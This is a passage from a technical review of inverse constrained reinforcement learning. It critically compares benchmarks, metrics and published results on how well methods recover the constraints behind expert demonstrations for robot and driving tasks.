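Both scores also depend on how well the policy was trained, so a correct constraint can still score badly. Liu and colleagues warn that even when the learned constraint matches the true one, the learned policy may not match the expert's, because the training method is sensitive to the Lagrange multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

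### The 2021 experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. In LapGridWorld, an agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise along a rectangular track on an 11-by-11 grid and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants it to keep moving clockwise, as the expert does, but an unconstrained agent earns more by stepping on and off one dollar tile.

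The other two tasks use the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant. HalfCheetah earns reward for the distance it covers at each step, and Ant for moving away from its starting area, both regardless of direction. Moving backwards is easier for both robots, so the experimenters closed off that direction by forbidding every position with x below −3.

They compared their method with two baselines. The first is a binary classifier trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and its output replaces φ in the policy step. The second is an adversarial baseline adapted from GAIL, which imitates an expert by training a policy against a classifier. It adds log φ to the known reward, so a state-action pair with φ near 0 carries a very large penalty.

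The experiments used five random seeds for LapGridWorld and ten for each robot. The results appear as curves, without a table. ICRL and the adversarial baseline both reached the expert's level, while the binary classifier did much worse.

On these tasks, the scores show that ICRL and the adversarial baseline both ruled out the forbidden region that an agent could enter for more reward, and both still allowed a good route. But the scores don't measure how much harmless behaviour each method also forbade.

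### Moving Ant's constraint to other robots

Anwar and colleagues trained two new agents under the constraints learned from Ant, using five seeds for each. One agent was Ant with two of its legs disabled. The other was Point, a simple robot that earns reward for circling the origin anticlockwise at a distance of 10.

The circle makes Point's task a good test for spurious prohibitions. The true constraint covers about 40% of the circle. Ant's expert had little reason to travel around the rest, because Ant earns reward by moving away from the origin. A constraint that forbids whatever Ant's expert did not do would therefore block much of Point's legal route.

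Only the agents trained under ICRL's constraint reached the expert's level. Agents trained under either baseline's constraint had no violations but earned less than the unconstrained agent, even though the unconstrained agent's runs end as soon as it crosses the line. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both baselines forbid too many state-action pairs.

The adversarial baseline is the more informative of the two because it had matched ICRL on the original Ant. The experimenters had to retrain φ on position alone for Point, but they describe no such retraining for the broken Ant. The broken Ant comparison is therefore good evidence that two constraints can produce the same scores on the original task and differ greatly on a new one.

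But the baselines may have failed for another reason. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, a classifier trained with equal weight on their data should output 0.5 everywhere. This does little harm while log φ is part of the reward, because every step loses the same amount. In the transfer test, however, the experimenters used 1 − φ as a cost, with a budget listed as zero. Every step would then have a cost of about 0.5, and the multiplier would keep rising until the agent went wherever the network's output was highest, regardless of reward. The agent would earn little and might well have no violations, even if the classifier had never rated a harmless place as more dangerous than the rest.

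ICRL has no such pull towards 0.5, because when p equals q only the permissiveness penalty acts, and it pushes φ towards 1. This could explain part of ICRL's advantage. The paper presents the penalty as part of ICRL's objective and doesn't mention it when describing the baselines. It lists one penalty weight per task but doesn't specify which methods used it. The baselines probably ran without the penalty, but they also had different loss functions, so either difference could account for the result. Repeating the transfer with ICRL at δ = 0 and at δ = 0.6, with nothing else changed, would isolate the penalty's effect, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

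*ILCL* uses a more systematic version of the transfer test to compare ICRL with other methods. It evaluates each learned constraint in the training environment and in newly generated ones, ten for its first task and four for each of the other two. It trains a fresh policy in each new environment and runs that policy 1,000 times from different starting points or with different goals.

### Five robots and a motorway

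The 2021 paper had only three training tasks of its own design. Liu and colleagues built a shared benchmark with five robot-control tasks and a driving simulator. HalfCheetah, Ant and a two-legged robot called Walker must not go below x = −3. Swimmer, which moves more easily forwards than backwards, must not go beyond x = 0.5. In the fifth task, a cart balances a pole and must not go below x = −0.015, although the reward is higher on the left.

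The driving tasks use HighD, a set of traffic recordings from German motorways, which the benchmark divides into 3,041 scenarios. The agent controls one car among the recorded ones and has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting another car. One version of the task limits the car's speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other requires a gap of at least 20 m to other cars. Liu and colleagues also tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s but rejected them because the car starts above the limit in many scenarios, so even a perfect policy would violate it.

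The experts are programs trained with full knowledge of the true constraint, using proximal policy optimization with a Lagrange multiplier. The experimenters kept only the experts' runs without violations. They chose the thresholds so that an agent unaware of the constraint tends to break it, so a missed prohibition is likely to show up in the scores. The experimenters don't guarantee that the experts earn the highest possible reward, and on some easier tasks the learners did better than the expert.

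The benchmark compares four methods. Two of them, the adversarial method and the binary classifier, follow the 2021 baselines. The third is Anwar and colleagues' method, listed below as maximum entropy, and the fourth is variational ICRL, which learns a distribution for φ. Each result is the average feasible reward followed by the share of runs with a violation. The robot results use five training seeds and the driving results use three.

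| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,478; 0% | 870; 47% | 3,025; 40% | 3,806; 0% |
| Ant | 7,214; 0% | 11,956; 0% | 8,546; 0% | 13,670; 2% |
| Pendulum | 0.85; 100% | 5.73; 58% | 1.02; 73% | 6.64; 39% |
| Walker | 28; 0% | 49; 0% | 127; 19% | 93; 7% |
| Swimmer | 578; 42% | 142; 84% | 64; 88% | 191; 59% |
| Driving, speed limit | −19; 14% | −0.3; 33% | 1.0; 31% | −0.9; 24% |
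| Driving, minimum gap | −17; 19% | 3.8; 33% | 2.2; 41% | 4.6; 31% |

The paper's main text defines feasible reward as the reward collected before the first violation, while its captions describe it as the reward from runs without any violation. The numbers fit the main text's definition, because the adversarial method violated the pendulum constraint in every run and still has a feasible reward of 0.85.

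Liu and colleagues find that the variational method generally does best, though no method is best on every task. The paper describes a term that limits the size of the constraint only for the maximum-entropy and variational methods. As in 2021, the methods differ in too many other ways for the table to isolate that term's effect.

### Reading the table for both errors

On HalfCheetah, the maximum-entropy method violated the constraint in 40% of runs. Either it did not learn the whole constraint, or its policy violated a constraint it had learned. Anwar and colleagues had reported expert-level results for the same method on nearly the same task. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a brief violation counts against the whole run in the benchmark but barely changes an average over time steps. The networks also differ, with three hidden layers of 64 units in the benchmark and one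 layer of 20 in the earlier experiment.

The two papers also rank the methods differently on Ant. The binary classifier did much worse than ICRL in the 2021 paper, but in the benchmark it earned 40% more reward than the maximum-entropy method, and neither had any constraint violations.

No method had more than 2% violations on Ant, so only the reward separates them there. The adversarial method earned about half as much as the variational one. Its constraint might forbid useful movements, or its policy might have trained less well, and the two scores don't show which. Walker's results are ambiguous in the same way. The adversarial method earned 28 with no violations, but a Walker run ends when the robot falls over, so the robot may have fallen before it could reach x = −3.

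In the driving tasks, the adversarial method has the lowest violation rates and by far the worst rewards. Liu and colleagues found that its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars did. Leaving the road shortens the run, which gives the car less time to speed or get too close to another car, so the low violation rate is poor evidence that the method learned the right constraint. The other three methods have average rewards between −0.9 and 4.6, but their standard deviations of 10 to 12 are too large to rank them.

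The pendulum is the hardest case to interpret. The cart earns 0.1 per step at x ≥ 0 and 1 per step at x ≤ −0.01, so the best legal positions lie in a strip only 0.005 wide, between −0.015 and −0.01. A cart that stayed at x ≥ 0 and balanced the pole for all 100 steps would earn 10 with no violations. Every method in the table averaged less than that. The reward is flat to the left of −0.01, so the cart earns nothing extra by crossing the limit at −0.015. The violations may have occurred because the networks put the boundary in the wrong place, or because the policies could not hold the cart still enough to stay inside it.

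The published measures of uncertainty don't help much. In the robot tasks, the "standard deviation" listed for each violation rate p is within 0.03 of p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, so it may not show how much results differ between training seeds. For the significance tests, Liu and colleagues compare 100 runs from each trained policy, repeat this for every seed and average the p-values. Five policies per method are still a small sample, no matter how many times each one runs. The main table also marks the classifier's 47% violation rate on HalfCheetah as significantly worse than the variational method's 0%, although the appendix gives a p-value of 0.079 for that comparison.

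### Faulty demonstrations, noise and two constraints

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on demonstrations in which the expert sometimes breaks the rule. They inserted random actions during recording until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recordings contained a violation. As this share rose, violation rates went up and feasible rewards went down. The adversarial method and the classifier degraded most. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although it also did much worse at 80%.

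The permissiveness penalty is unlikely to be why it coped, because a higher δ makes the network more likely to permit a forbidden pair that the expert entered by accident. But the percentages in this experiment count every recording with at least one bad step. The expert's share of visits to any particular forbidden pair could be much lower, so we can't compare these percentages with the limits on q/p that we derived earlier. The experiment also never varies δ.

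A second test added random noise to the robots' movements at each step. The methods performed well at standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.01 and generally began to fail at 0.1. A moderate amount of noise even lowered the violation rate for the classifier and the maximum-entropy method. Liu and colleagues explain that the noise led these methods to learn stricter constraints. If so, part of the improvement may have come from extra spurious prohibitions, which the violation rate doesn't measure.

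A third test combined the speed limit and the minimum gap in one driving task. The learners' rewards fell sharply compared with the single-constraint tasks, while the violation rates stayed about the same. Spurious prohibitions from the two constraints might have added up, leaving the car few permitted manoeuvres. But two true constraints also permit fewer manoeuvres than one, so even a perfect learner should lose some reward. We would need to know how much reward an agent loses when it is given both true constraints to separate these effects.

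### When the true constraint is a single bound

Nearly every true constraint in these continuous tasks is a single limit on one quantity, such as position or speed, so spurious prohibitions could affect the scores in only a few places.

In HalfCheetah, the robot earns reward for distance in either direction. Once the network has blocked the way back, the best policy is to keep running forwards. If the learned boundary is at −1 instead of −3, the network wrongly forbids a strip two units wide, but both scores stay the same because the best policy doesn't use that strip. Wrongly forbidding areas ahead of the robot would reduce reward, but the expert runs that way too, so the demonstrations provide plenty of evidence that those areas are permitted. The network is therefore most likely to forbid too much in places where doing so is least likely to affect the scores.

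Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their true constraints are mostly linear. They argue that the tasks are still hard because, in the driving simulator, a method must find the relevant quantity among 78 inputs and recover the exact limit. That describes the learning problem fairly, but a method can score well without recovering the exact limit. On HalfCheetah, any limit between −3 and the starting point would be enough for a good score.

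The scores are more sensitive to errors in the learned constraint when the reward conflicts directly with the true constraint. Zhang and colleagues sort five robot tasks from a benchmark for offline methods by this criterion. Two of the tasks limit forward speed, which the reward encourages, so a learned limit that is too loose leads to violations and one that is too strict lowers the reward. The link between reward and constraint is weaker in the other three, which limit joint speeds, foot angle, and position.

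Even a speed limit may reveal little about whether a learned constraint is too strict. In the Ant version, the robot's reward at each step is its forward speed plus 1 for surviving, minus a penalty for effort, and its speed may not exceed 0.5. A learned limit of 0.4 would reduce the total reward by at most about 100 over 1,000 steps. A robot that stood still would earn 1,000 with no violations, and the best legal policy could earn no more than 1,500, so a method that forbids all forward movement can still get two-thirds of that maximum.

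### Later tests of the same methods

Few researchers seem to have re-run the benchmark in 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues repeated its HalfCheetah task in 2026 as a side comparison, using only the part of their method that learns from the expert's own data. This part had fewer violations and a higher feasible reward than the classifier and the maximum-entropy method, and was about level with the adversarial method. This agrees with the original HalfCheetah results, where the adversarial method beat the other two. They published curves without numbers and left out the variational method. As we saw, a constraint can also be much too strict on HalfCheetah without lowering the score.

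Papadopoulos and Vouros ran a broader test in 2026, applying the official code for ICRL (the maximum-entropy method) and variational ICRL to four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks with safety costs. In one task the only constraint is a boundary. The others involve moving among obstacles, pressing buttons or pushing an object. A person steering the robots with a keyboard provided 40 demonstrations per task. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained each method with three seeds and evaluated it on 40 runs.

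The table gives average reward, then average safety cost. ICRL and unconstrained PPO (proximal policy optimization) both use the settings that worked best for the variational method.

| Task | Human | Unconstrained PPO | ICRL | Variational ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 11.4; 0 | 26.7; 57 | −0.5; 43 | 21.9; 63 |
| Point robot, circling within a boundary | 24.3; 0 | 32.6; 409 | 8.2; 34 | 26.3; 5 |
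| Car, pressing buttons | 14.1; 0 | 11.7; 432 | −15.8; 146 | −14.1; 35 |
| Car, pushing an object | 7.5; 0 | 0.7; 239 | 1.2; 179 | −9.1; 56 |

The variational method did best on the boundary task, which most resembles the robot tasks in the earlier benchmark. It earned slightly more than the human and had a low cost. On the goal task, it earned most of the unconstrained agent's reward but was no safer than that agent, so either it missed the prohibitions that mattered or its policy violated them. ICRL with its own best settings earned 23.2 on the goal task at a cost of 63. Unconstrained PPO with the same settings earned 23.6 at a cost of 61, so the learned constraint made almost no difference.

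On the two car tasks, the variational method's reward fell far below zero. The human earned 14.1 and 7.5 on the same tasks with zero cost, so it is possible to do well without violating the true constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that the method constrains the policy so much that it fails at the task. That is plausible, but the policies still had average costs of 35 and 56. If the learned constraint were merely too strict, the policies should have avoided danger. The constraint may have forbidden some safe behavior and allowed some unsafe behavior, or the policy may have failed to learn the task because it couldn't satisfy the constraint.

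For the pushing task, the paper's text and its table of trade-offs assign the two ICRL results to opposite settings. The figures above follow the table. If the text is correct instead, ICRL's reward would be 0.0 and its cost 203, still a modest improvement in safety.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned ICRL's regularization coefficient separately for each task to find a good balance between reward and true safety cost. This tuning requires knowing the true constraint, so the results may overstate how well ICRL performs without that knowledge. The comparison also covers only the tuned values, so it doesn't show whether a different coefficient would have replaced one error with the other.

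The balance between cost and reward is summarized by dividing the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in reward, both relative to an unconstrained agent trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic. On the pushing task this ratio is 1.16 for ICRL and 0.11 for the variational method, although ICRL reduced the cost by only 27% and the variational method by 77%. A constraint that forbids very little can get a high ratio because it hardly lowers the reward. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether a method's constraint forbids too little or too much, and the separate figures for cost and reward are more useful.

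Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated the goal and pushing tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations. More data should reduce the spurious prohibitions caused by chance gaps in the demonstrations, but most methods generally got worse. After accounting for variation between seeds, ICRL and the variational method often had a higher cost than the unconstrained agent. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's driving style changed over several days of recording, and that the conflicting examples made the learned constraints too broad or badly calibrated. Reward and cost alone can't confirm this, because an overly broad constraint and a badly trained policy could produce the same scores.

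## Benchmarks that compare the learned constraint with the true one

An evaluator who knows the true constraint can also compare the learned constraint with it without training a policy. Few papers do this, and those that do use different measures.

Suppose a map has 100 cells and the true constraint forbids 20 of them. The *spurious rate* is the share of the 80 permitted cells that the learned constraint forbids, and the *missed rate* is the share of the 20 forbidden cells that the learned constraint permits. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of cells that both constraints forbid divided by the number that at least one forbids. The *admission rate* is the share of all test cells, or of recorded transitions, that the learned constraint permits. In this example, it should permit 80% of the cells.

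| Learned constraint | Spurious rate | Missed rate | IoU | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right 20 cells | 0% | 0% | 1 | 80% |
| The right 20 and 20 others | 25% | 0% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 10 of the right 20 | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 90% |
| 10 of the right 20 and 10 others | 12.5% | 50% | 0.33 | 80% |
| Every cell | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0% |
| No cell | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

IoU doesn't show whether a constraint forbids too much or too little. A constraint that contains the true one and is twice its size scores 0.50, as does one that forbids only half of the truly forbidden cells and nothing else. IoU also favours forbidding too much, because forbidding every cell scores 0.20 and forbidding none scores 0. The admission rate shows the direction of the error, but wrongly forbidden and wrongly admitted cells can cancel out. The constraint in the fourth row admits exactly the right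 share of cells, yet half of the cells it forbids should be allowed.

Even the two error rates depend on the choice of denominator. Scobee and Sastry divide the number of spurious prohibitions by the number of learned prohibitions, which gives the second row a rate of 50% instead of 25%.

These four measures need a cut-off that turns φ into a yes-or-no answer, but *AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden pair gets a lower φ than a randomly chosen permitted pair, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. A network that outputs 0.6 for every forbidden pair and 0.9 for every permitted one has an AUC of 1, even though it forbids nothing at a cut-off of 0.5.

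All five measures also depend on where the evaluator tests. For example, the thin fence that keeps an agent out of the 10-metre square discussed earlier covers only 19% of the square. If the evaluator tests evenly spaced points, the fence has a missed rate of 81%, even though no agent that starts outside would break the rule.

### Grid worlds

In the appendix to the 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested how well the methods recover the exact least restrictive constraint. They built a 7-by-7 grid with four layouts of forbidden cells and ran the same four methods on each, replacing policy-gradient training with policy iteration, which suits small discrete problems. They then plotted the recovered constraints next to the true ones.

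The recovered constraint maps differ considerably from the true ones, and in most settings the recovered constraint is larger. Every method except the adversarial one still produced a policy that closely matched the expert's, so a score based on the policy alone would not have revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that the size-limiting term in the maximum-entropy and variational methods has limited impact.

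That conclusion fits the simplified model, in which no δ below 1 can protect a harmless pair that the learner uses and the expert never does. But the experiment is weak evidence about the term itself. Liu and colleagues give no error rates for the maps, and they compare whole methods instead of running one method with and without the term, so the maps might have been even larger without it.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the opposite error. It tests six exploration strategies on four grid worlds, and in two of them the methods learn only a fraction of the true constraint. The paper attributes this to the search for the smallest constraint that explains the expert, which omits forbidden cells that the agent would gain no extra reward by entering. Both errors can occur on the same map, with too many prohibitions along the learner's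 old routes and too few in places it never had a reason to visit. An evaluator could therefore report the share of forbidden cells missed separately for those on a rewarding route and for the rest.

More demonstrations should reduce both false positives and false negatives, because they add information instead of just shifting the cut-off. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), an earlier paper by Glazier and colleagues, tests this for soft constraints. Both errors fell strongly as the number of demonstrations grew.

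Bayesian methods give each state a probability of being forbidden, so their error rates depend on the cut-off too. In the five-route example with a 90% prior, a cut-off of 50% recovered the true constraint, but a cut-off of 30% would also wrongly forbid D. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) also proposes a hierarchical version, which infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines them. The paper describes its estimates as accurate and requiring little computation. An evaluator would need both error rates at several cut-offs to compare a Bayesian method with a neural one.

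### Squared error

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, avoid the cut-off in another way. They average the squared difference between the learned cost, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the true cost, which is 0 or 1, over an even grid of the constraint network's inputs. They call this the constraint mean squared error.

Their own method learns soft constraints. It keeps a mixture of every policy the learner has used so far and raises the mixture's cost while holding the expert's average cost within a budget. It gives most weight to runs least like the expert's, so shared behaviour causes fewer conflicting updates. The baselines include an adversarial method and Anwar and colleagues' ICRL, with a regularization coefficient of 0.6 on every task. The table gives the average error over five seeds.

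| Task | Adversarial | ICRL | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid world B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart and pole, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart and pole, stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

On any task with a yes-or-no constraint, a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.25. ICRL's error was higher than this on three of the six tasks. On Ant, the test points run from −5 to 5, and the true constraint forbids the roughly 40% of them below −1, so a network that permitted everything would have an error of about 0.40. ICRL's error was 0.41, with almost no variation between seeds, so its network may have permitted nearly everything. The squared error alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish permitting a forbidden point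 from forbidding a permitted one.

When the learned boundary is sharp, each unit of displacement adds about 0.10 to the error on these two robot tasks. An error of 0.05 on HalfCheetah therefore corresponds to a boundary about half a unit from the true one, in either direction.

HalfCheetah is another case where the learned constraint and the policy differ in quality. ICRL learned the worst constraint of the three methods but imitated the expert best. Gaurav and colleagues measure the distance between the learner's visits and the expert's, which was 7.5 for ICRL, 10.2 for their own method and 14.4 for the adversarial baseline, although the distances vary a lot between seeds.

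ICRL's settings may have hurt its results. Gaurav and colleagues say it might need tuning for each environment, and they moved the robots' limit from −3 to −1 to make the tasks harder. Network size does not explain ICRL's errors, because when they trained the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 units, directly on the true constraint, the error rounded to zero on all six tasks. A single layer of 64 units left errors of 0.06 and 0.09 on the grid worlds, so networks that are too small could cause part of the error in other experiments.

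In side experiments, Gaurav and colleagues varied two settings discussed earlier, the cost budget and the randomness of moves. Raising the budget on the grid worlds gave more state-action pairs a high cost and increased the error, as we would expect if a looser budget lets the learner keep visiting forbidden places. Adding random slips to the first grid world reduced their method's error from 0.08 to 0.02 when moves slipped 10% of the time, but the error returned to 0.08 at 50%. They explain that a few slips take the agent to more states. Moderate noise also lowered the violation rate in the 2023 benchmark, but that result came from a different method, and in this experiment the learned constraint itself became more accurate.

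Gaurav and colleagues also used recordings of real motorway traffic, where nobody knows the true constraint. ICRL and the adversarial baseline assigned a high cost to more of the states the human drivers visited than Gaurav and colleagues' method did. At about 40 m/s, the two baselines required a gap of 160 to 180 m to the car in front, compared with 125 to 150 m for their method. If we treat the drivers' behaviour as acceptable, the high costs on states they visited are probably spurious, and a regularization coefficient of 0.6 did not prevent them.

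### Optimality and synthetic counterfactuals

Zhang and colleagues report the most detailed direct measurements. Their 2026 method uses two losses to train a constraint c(s, a), which forbids a state-action pair wherever c is positive. Both losses use f̂, a learned model of the dynamics.

The expert-side loss uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best point of a well-behaved constrained problem. Suppose a driver earns reward for speed and holds exactly 100 km/h on an empty road. Going faster would earn more, so something must be holding the driver back, and the boundary of the constraint probably lies at 100. For each expert step, the loss adds four terms:

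‖∇(−r + λc + ν·(f̂ − s′))‖² + 10 max(c, 0)² + 0.01 (λc)² + 0.1 |c|

The first term is small when the effect of the reward balances the effects of the constraint and the dynamics, which are weighted by the multipliers λ and ν respectively. The second term penalizes forbidding anything the expert did. The third enforces complementary slackness, which means that λ can be nonzero only at the constraint's boundary. The last, the *activity term*, keeps the boundary close to the demonstrations.

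The exact KKT conditions link all the steps of a run. When Zhang and colleagues trained with these conditions, the loss became infinite or undefined on two robot tasks and the reward collapsed on the others. They instead treat each step separately, which makes the loss an approximation.

The second loss uses *counterfactuals*, the higher-reward runs that the method generates inside the learned model, each by perturbing 24 consecutive expert actions. Each run's return includes an estimate of the reward after the last step, so that a short-term gain with bad consequences doesn't count as an improvement. The loss trains the average of c along each counterfactual to exceed a positive margin.

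Because the loss averages over the whole run, it can raise c on permitted states that come before a forbidden one. Zhang and colleagues checked the retained runs against the true constraint. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the runs contained a violation, but only 75% to 100% of their individual states were forbidden. On HalfCheetah, no run violated the constraint at its first step, and 83% did at the last.

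### One number and four mazes

The main comparison is with ICSDICE, the offline method by Quan and colleagues described earlier. ICSDICE learns from both expert recordings and recordings that may contain violations, whereas Zhang and colleagues' constraint learner learns only from expert recordings.

When the form of the constraint is known and only one number is missing, the error can be measured as the signed difference between the learned and true values. Zhang and colleagues estimate that number with a separate optimization that uses one expert run. On HalfCheetah, where the true limit is −3, their estimate was −2.98 and ICSDICE's was −1.23, which wrongly forbids a strip 1.77 units wide. On Ant, with the same true limit, their estimate was −2.05, which is also too strict, while ICSDICE's was −3.99, which allows almost one unit of the forbidden region. ICSDICE can thus err in opposite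 directions on two similar tasks. A policy score would probably not reveal the HalfCheetah error.

The next test uses neural constraints in four flat mazes with differently shaped obstacles and scores each constraint on a grid of 161 by 161 positions. Zhang and colleagues' method had a mean IoU of 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method they adapted to output a constraint. Its lead over ICSDICE was largest in the maze with a disk-shaped obstacle (0.815 against 0.428) and smallest in a maze called Wide (0.724 against 0.600).

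Different methods score positions on different scales, so the experimenters declared the top-scoring 15% of positions forbidden for every method. If the true region also covers 15% of a maze, an IoU of 0.707 means that about 83% of the positions declared forbidden are truly forbidden, and 0.425 means about 60%. But fixing the area hides any difference in how restrictive the methods are. Two networks that rank the positions the same way get the same IoU, even if one would forbid half the maze at its own cut-off and the other would forbid none of it.

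The choice of 15% also gives every method the approximate size of the true region, which nobody would know in a real application. An IoU of 0.815 on the disk is possible only if that region covers between about 12% and 18% of the map.

Zhang and colleagues then planned routes through the mazes under each learned constraint. The table gives the share of time steps spent inside the true obstacle, followed by the return.

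| Maze | Planner with the true map | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8%; −58.2 | 17.4%; −45.8 | 4.2%; −55.6 |
| Wide | 3.2%; −70.2 | 20.0%; −63.4 | 8.5%; −68.5 |
| Disk | 0%; −48.5 | 14.0%; −47.1 | 8.0%; −48.3 |
| Zigzag | 6.0%; −68.3 | 20.9%; −56.4 | 9.3%; −62.4 |

Even with the true map, the controller sometimes clips the corner of an obstacle. Both methods had higher returns than the planner with the true map on all four mazes, but they also spent more time inside the obstacles, which suggests that they missed some prohibitions. Of the two, ICSDICE had the higher return and took more dangerous routes.

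### Five robots without a fixed area

The robot tasks use each network's own cut-off at c = 0. A policy trained under Zhang and colleagues' constraint had fewer violations than one trained under ICSDICE's on all five tasks, with 35% fewer on HalfCheetah and 97% fewer on an Ant with a speed limit. It earned slightly more reward on two tasks, an Ant with limited joint speeds and a one-legged robot called Hopper, and less on the other three. Policy training still used the recordings that may contain violations, minus the transitions that the learned constraint forbids.

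These scores don't show whether the constraint was more accurate than ICSDICE's or just stricter. An ablation compares constraints trained with the counterfactual loss alone, the expert-side loss alone, and both. It helps assess strictness because it measures admission rates and AUC on the recordings that may contain violations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report these measures for ICSDICE.

| Task | True share permitted | Admitted, counterfactuals only | Admitted, expert side only | Admitted, both | AUC, both |
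|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.774 | 0 | 0.992 | 0.681 | 0.831 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 0.632 | 0 | 0.890 | 0.528 | 0.616 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 0.453 | 0 | 0.586 | 0.241 | 0.602 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 0.512 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.360 | 0.993 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.259 | 0 | 0.692 | 0.203 | 0.705 |

Counterfactuals alone gave the best average ranking, with a mean AUC of 0.778, but the resulting constraint forbade every transition because the loss raises c on the counterfactuals and never lowers it anywhere. Policies trained under that constraint earned almost no reward. On the Ant with limited joint speeds, the policy still broke the true constraint in 163 of 1,000 steps, because a constraint that forbids all the training data leaves the policy with nothing to learn from.

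The network trained with only the expert-side loss admitted too much on four of the five tasks, because that loss gave it no training signal about what to forbid away from the demonstrations. Its mean AUC was only 0.564. HalfCheetah was the exception, with an AUC of 0.976 and an admission rate that was too low.

With both losses, the mean AUC was 0.749 and the admission rate was off by 0.123 on average. This error is only slightly smaller than the 0.141 average error of a constraint that admits a random half of the transitions on every task.

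The combined method's learned constraint admitted too few transitions on all five tasks, which sets a minimum for the spurious rate, the share of permitted transitions that it wrongly forbids. On Hopper, the true constraint permits 45.3% of transitions and the learned one admits 24.1%, so the spurious rate is at least 47%. The minimum is 30% on HalfCheetah and 12% on the Ant with a speed limit. Some of the reduction in violations may therefore come from forbidding too much.

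Other checks varied the counterfactual runs. Violations increased when the runs lasted 12 or 48 steps instead of 24, and when only the best quarter of the runs were kept instead of every run that beat the expert. In another test, a neural network replaced the known reward. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations on all five tasks, including a drop from 134 to 51 per 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah. But the training used the slope of the true reward, so this test doesn't show that the method works when the reward is unknown.

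### Ranking pairs and placing the boundary

A learned constraint must rank forbidden pairs below permitted ones and put the boundary at the right point in that ranking. The ablation separates these two requirements. The constraints learned for HalfCheetah and Hopper need different corrections, and we can estimate how much the corrections differ if we assume that the scores of permitted and forbidden transitions are normally distributed with equal variance.

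| Task and boundary | Spurious rate | Missed rate |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, admitting the correct 51% | about 4% | about 4% |
| Hopper, as learned, admitting 24% | about 70% | about 19% |
| Hopper, admitting the correct 45% | about 47% | about 39% |

On HalfCheetah, the ranking is almost perfect, so moving the boundary would remove most of the spurious rate, which is now at least 30%. On Hopper, moving the boundary would mostly exchange one type of error for the other, and only better evidence about which transitions are forbidden would reduce both.

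The activity term affects placement. In a reduced version of the method that keeps the counterfactuals but drops the first and third expert-side terms, removing the activity term raised the mean admission rate from 0.06 to 0.22 and brought the rate closer to the truth on every task. The mean AUC stayed at 0.65, and no task's AUC changed by more than 0.04.

The activity term discourages permissive constraints, so removing it is the closest published experiment to adding a penalty that encourages them. This change moved the boundary outwards but did not improve the ranking.

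The comparison is limited because Zhang and colleagues did not remove the activity term from the full method, where its effect may be smaller because the complementary-slackness term can have a similar effect. In their formula, λ is 100 times the sigmoid of c. At c = −1, the slackness term adds 7.2 to the loss and the activity term adds only 0.1. The slackness term pulls c back towards zero when c is above about −1.3, but pushes it further away when c is below that.

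The simplified model for δ leads to the same conclusion about placement, because raising δ moves the limit on q/p without changing how the pairs rank by that ratio. Pairs that the expert never visits all tie at the end of the ranking, so δ can't separate the lion's bridge from the harmless path to it. A permissiveness penalty should therefore help where the ranking is good but the boundary is too strict, as on HalfCheetah, and reduce one kind of error while increasing the other where the ranking is poor.

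This division could be less clear in real training, because the network scores all pairs with the same weights. Changing δ also changes which pairs the next policy visits, and therefore the data for the next round. A direct test would train the same method at several values of δ and report the admission rate and AUC for each, first with the learner's runs held fixed and then with the full loop. The test should compute AUC from the network's raw scores, because if φ has settled at 0 or 1, AUC reduces to the average of the shares of permitted and forbidden pairs that the network classifies correctly. A change in the boundary would then look like a change in the ranking.

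## Whether richer demonstrations or plain reward learning remove the need for the penalty

A permissiveness penalty can't distinguish the lion's bridge from the harmless path that leads to it, because the expert uses neither. One group of researchers instead collects demonstrations of several tasks, hoping that some expert will take the path. Another drops the separate constraint and learns a correction to the reward.

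### One constraint for several experts

In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning one constraint shared across tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses it with neural networks. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whatever chore it is doing.

They treat the problem as a game. Each task k has its own known reward and its own expert, and every round has two moves:

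1. For each task, a policy player finds the policy πₖ that earns the most reward while its cost stays within the budget.
2. A constraint player picks a single cost function c for all the tasks, to maximize Σₖ [Jᶜ(πₖ) − Jᶜ(expert k)], the amount by which the learners' costs exceed the experts'.

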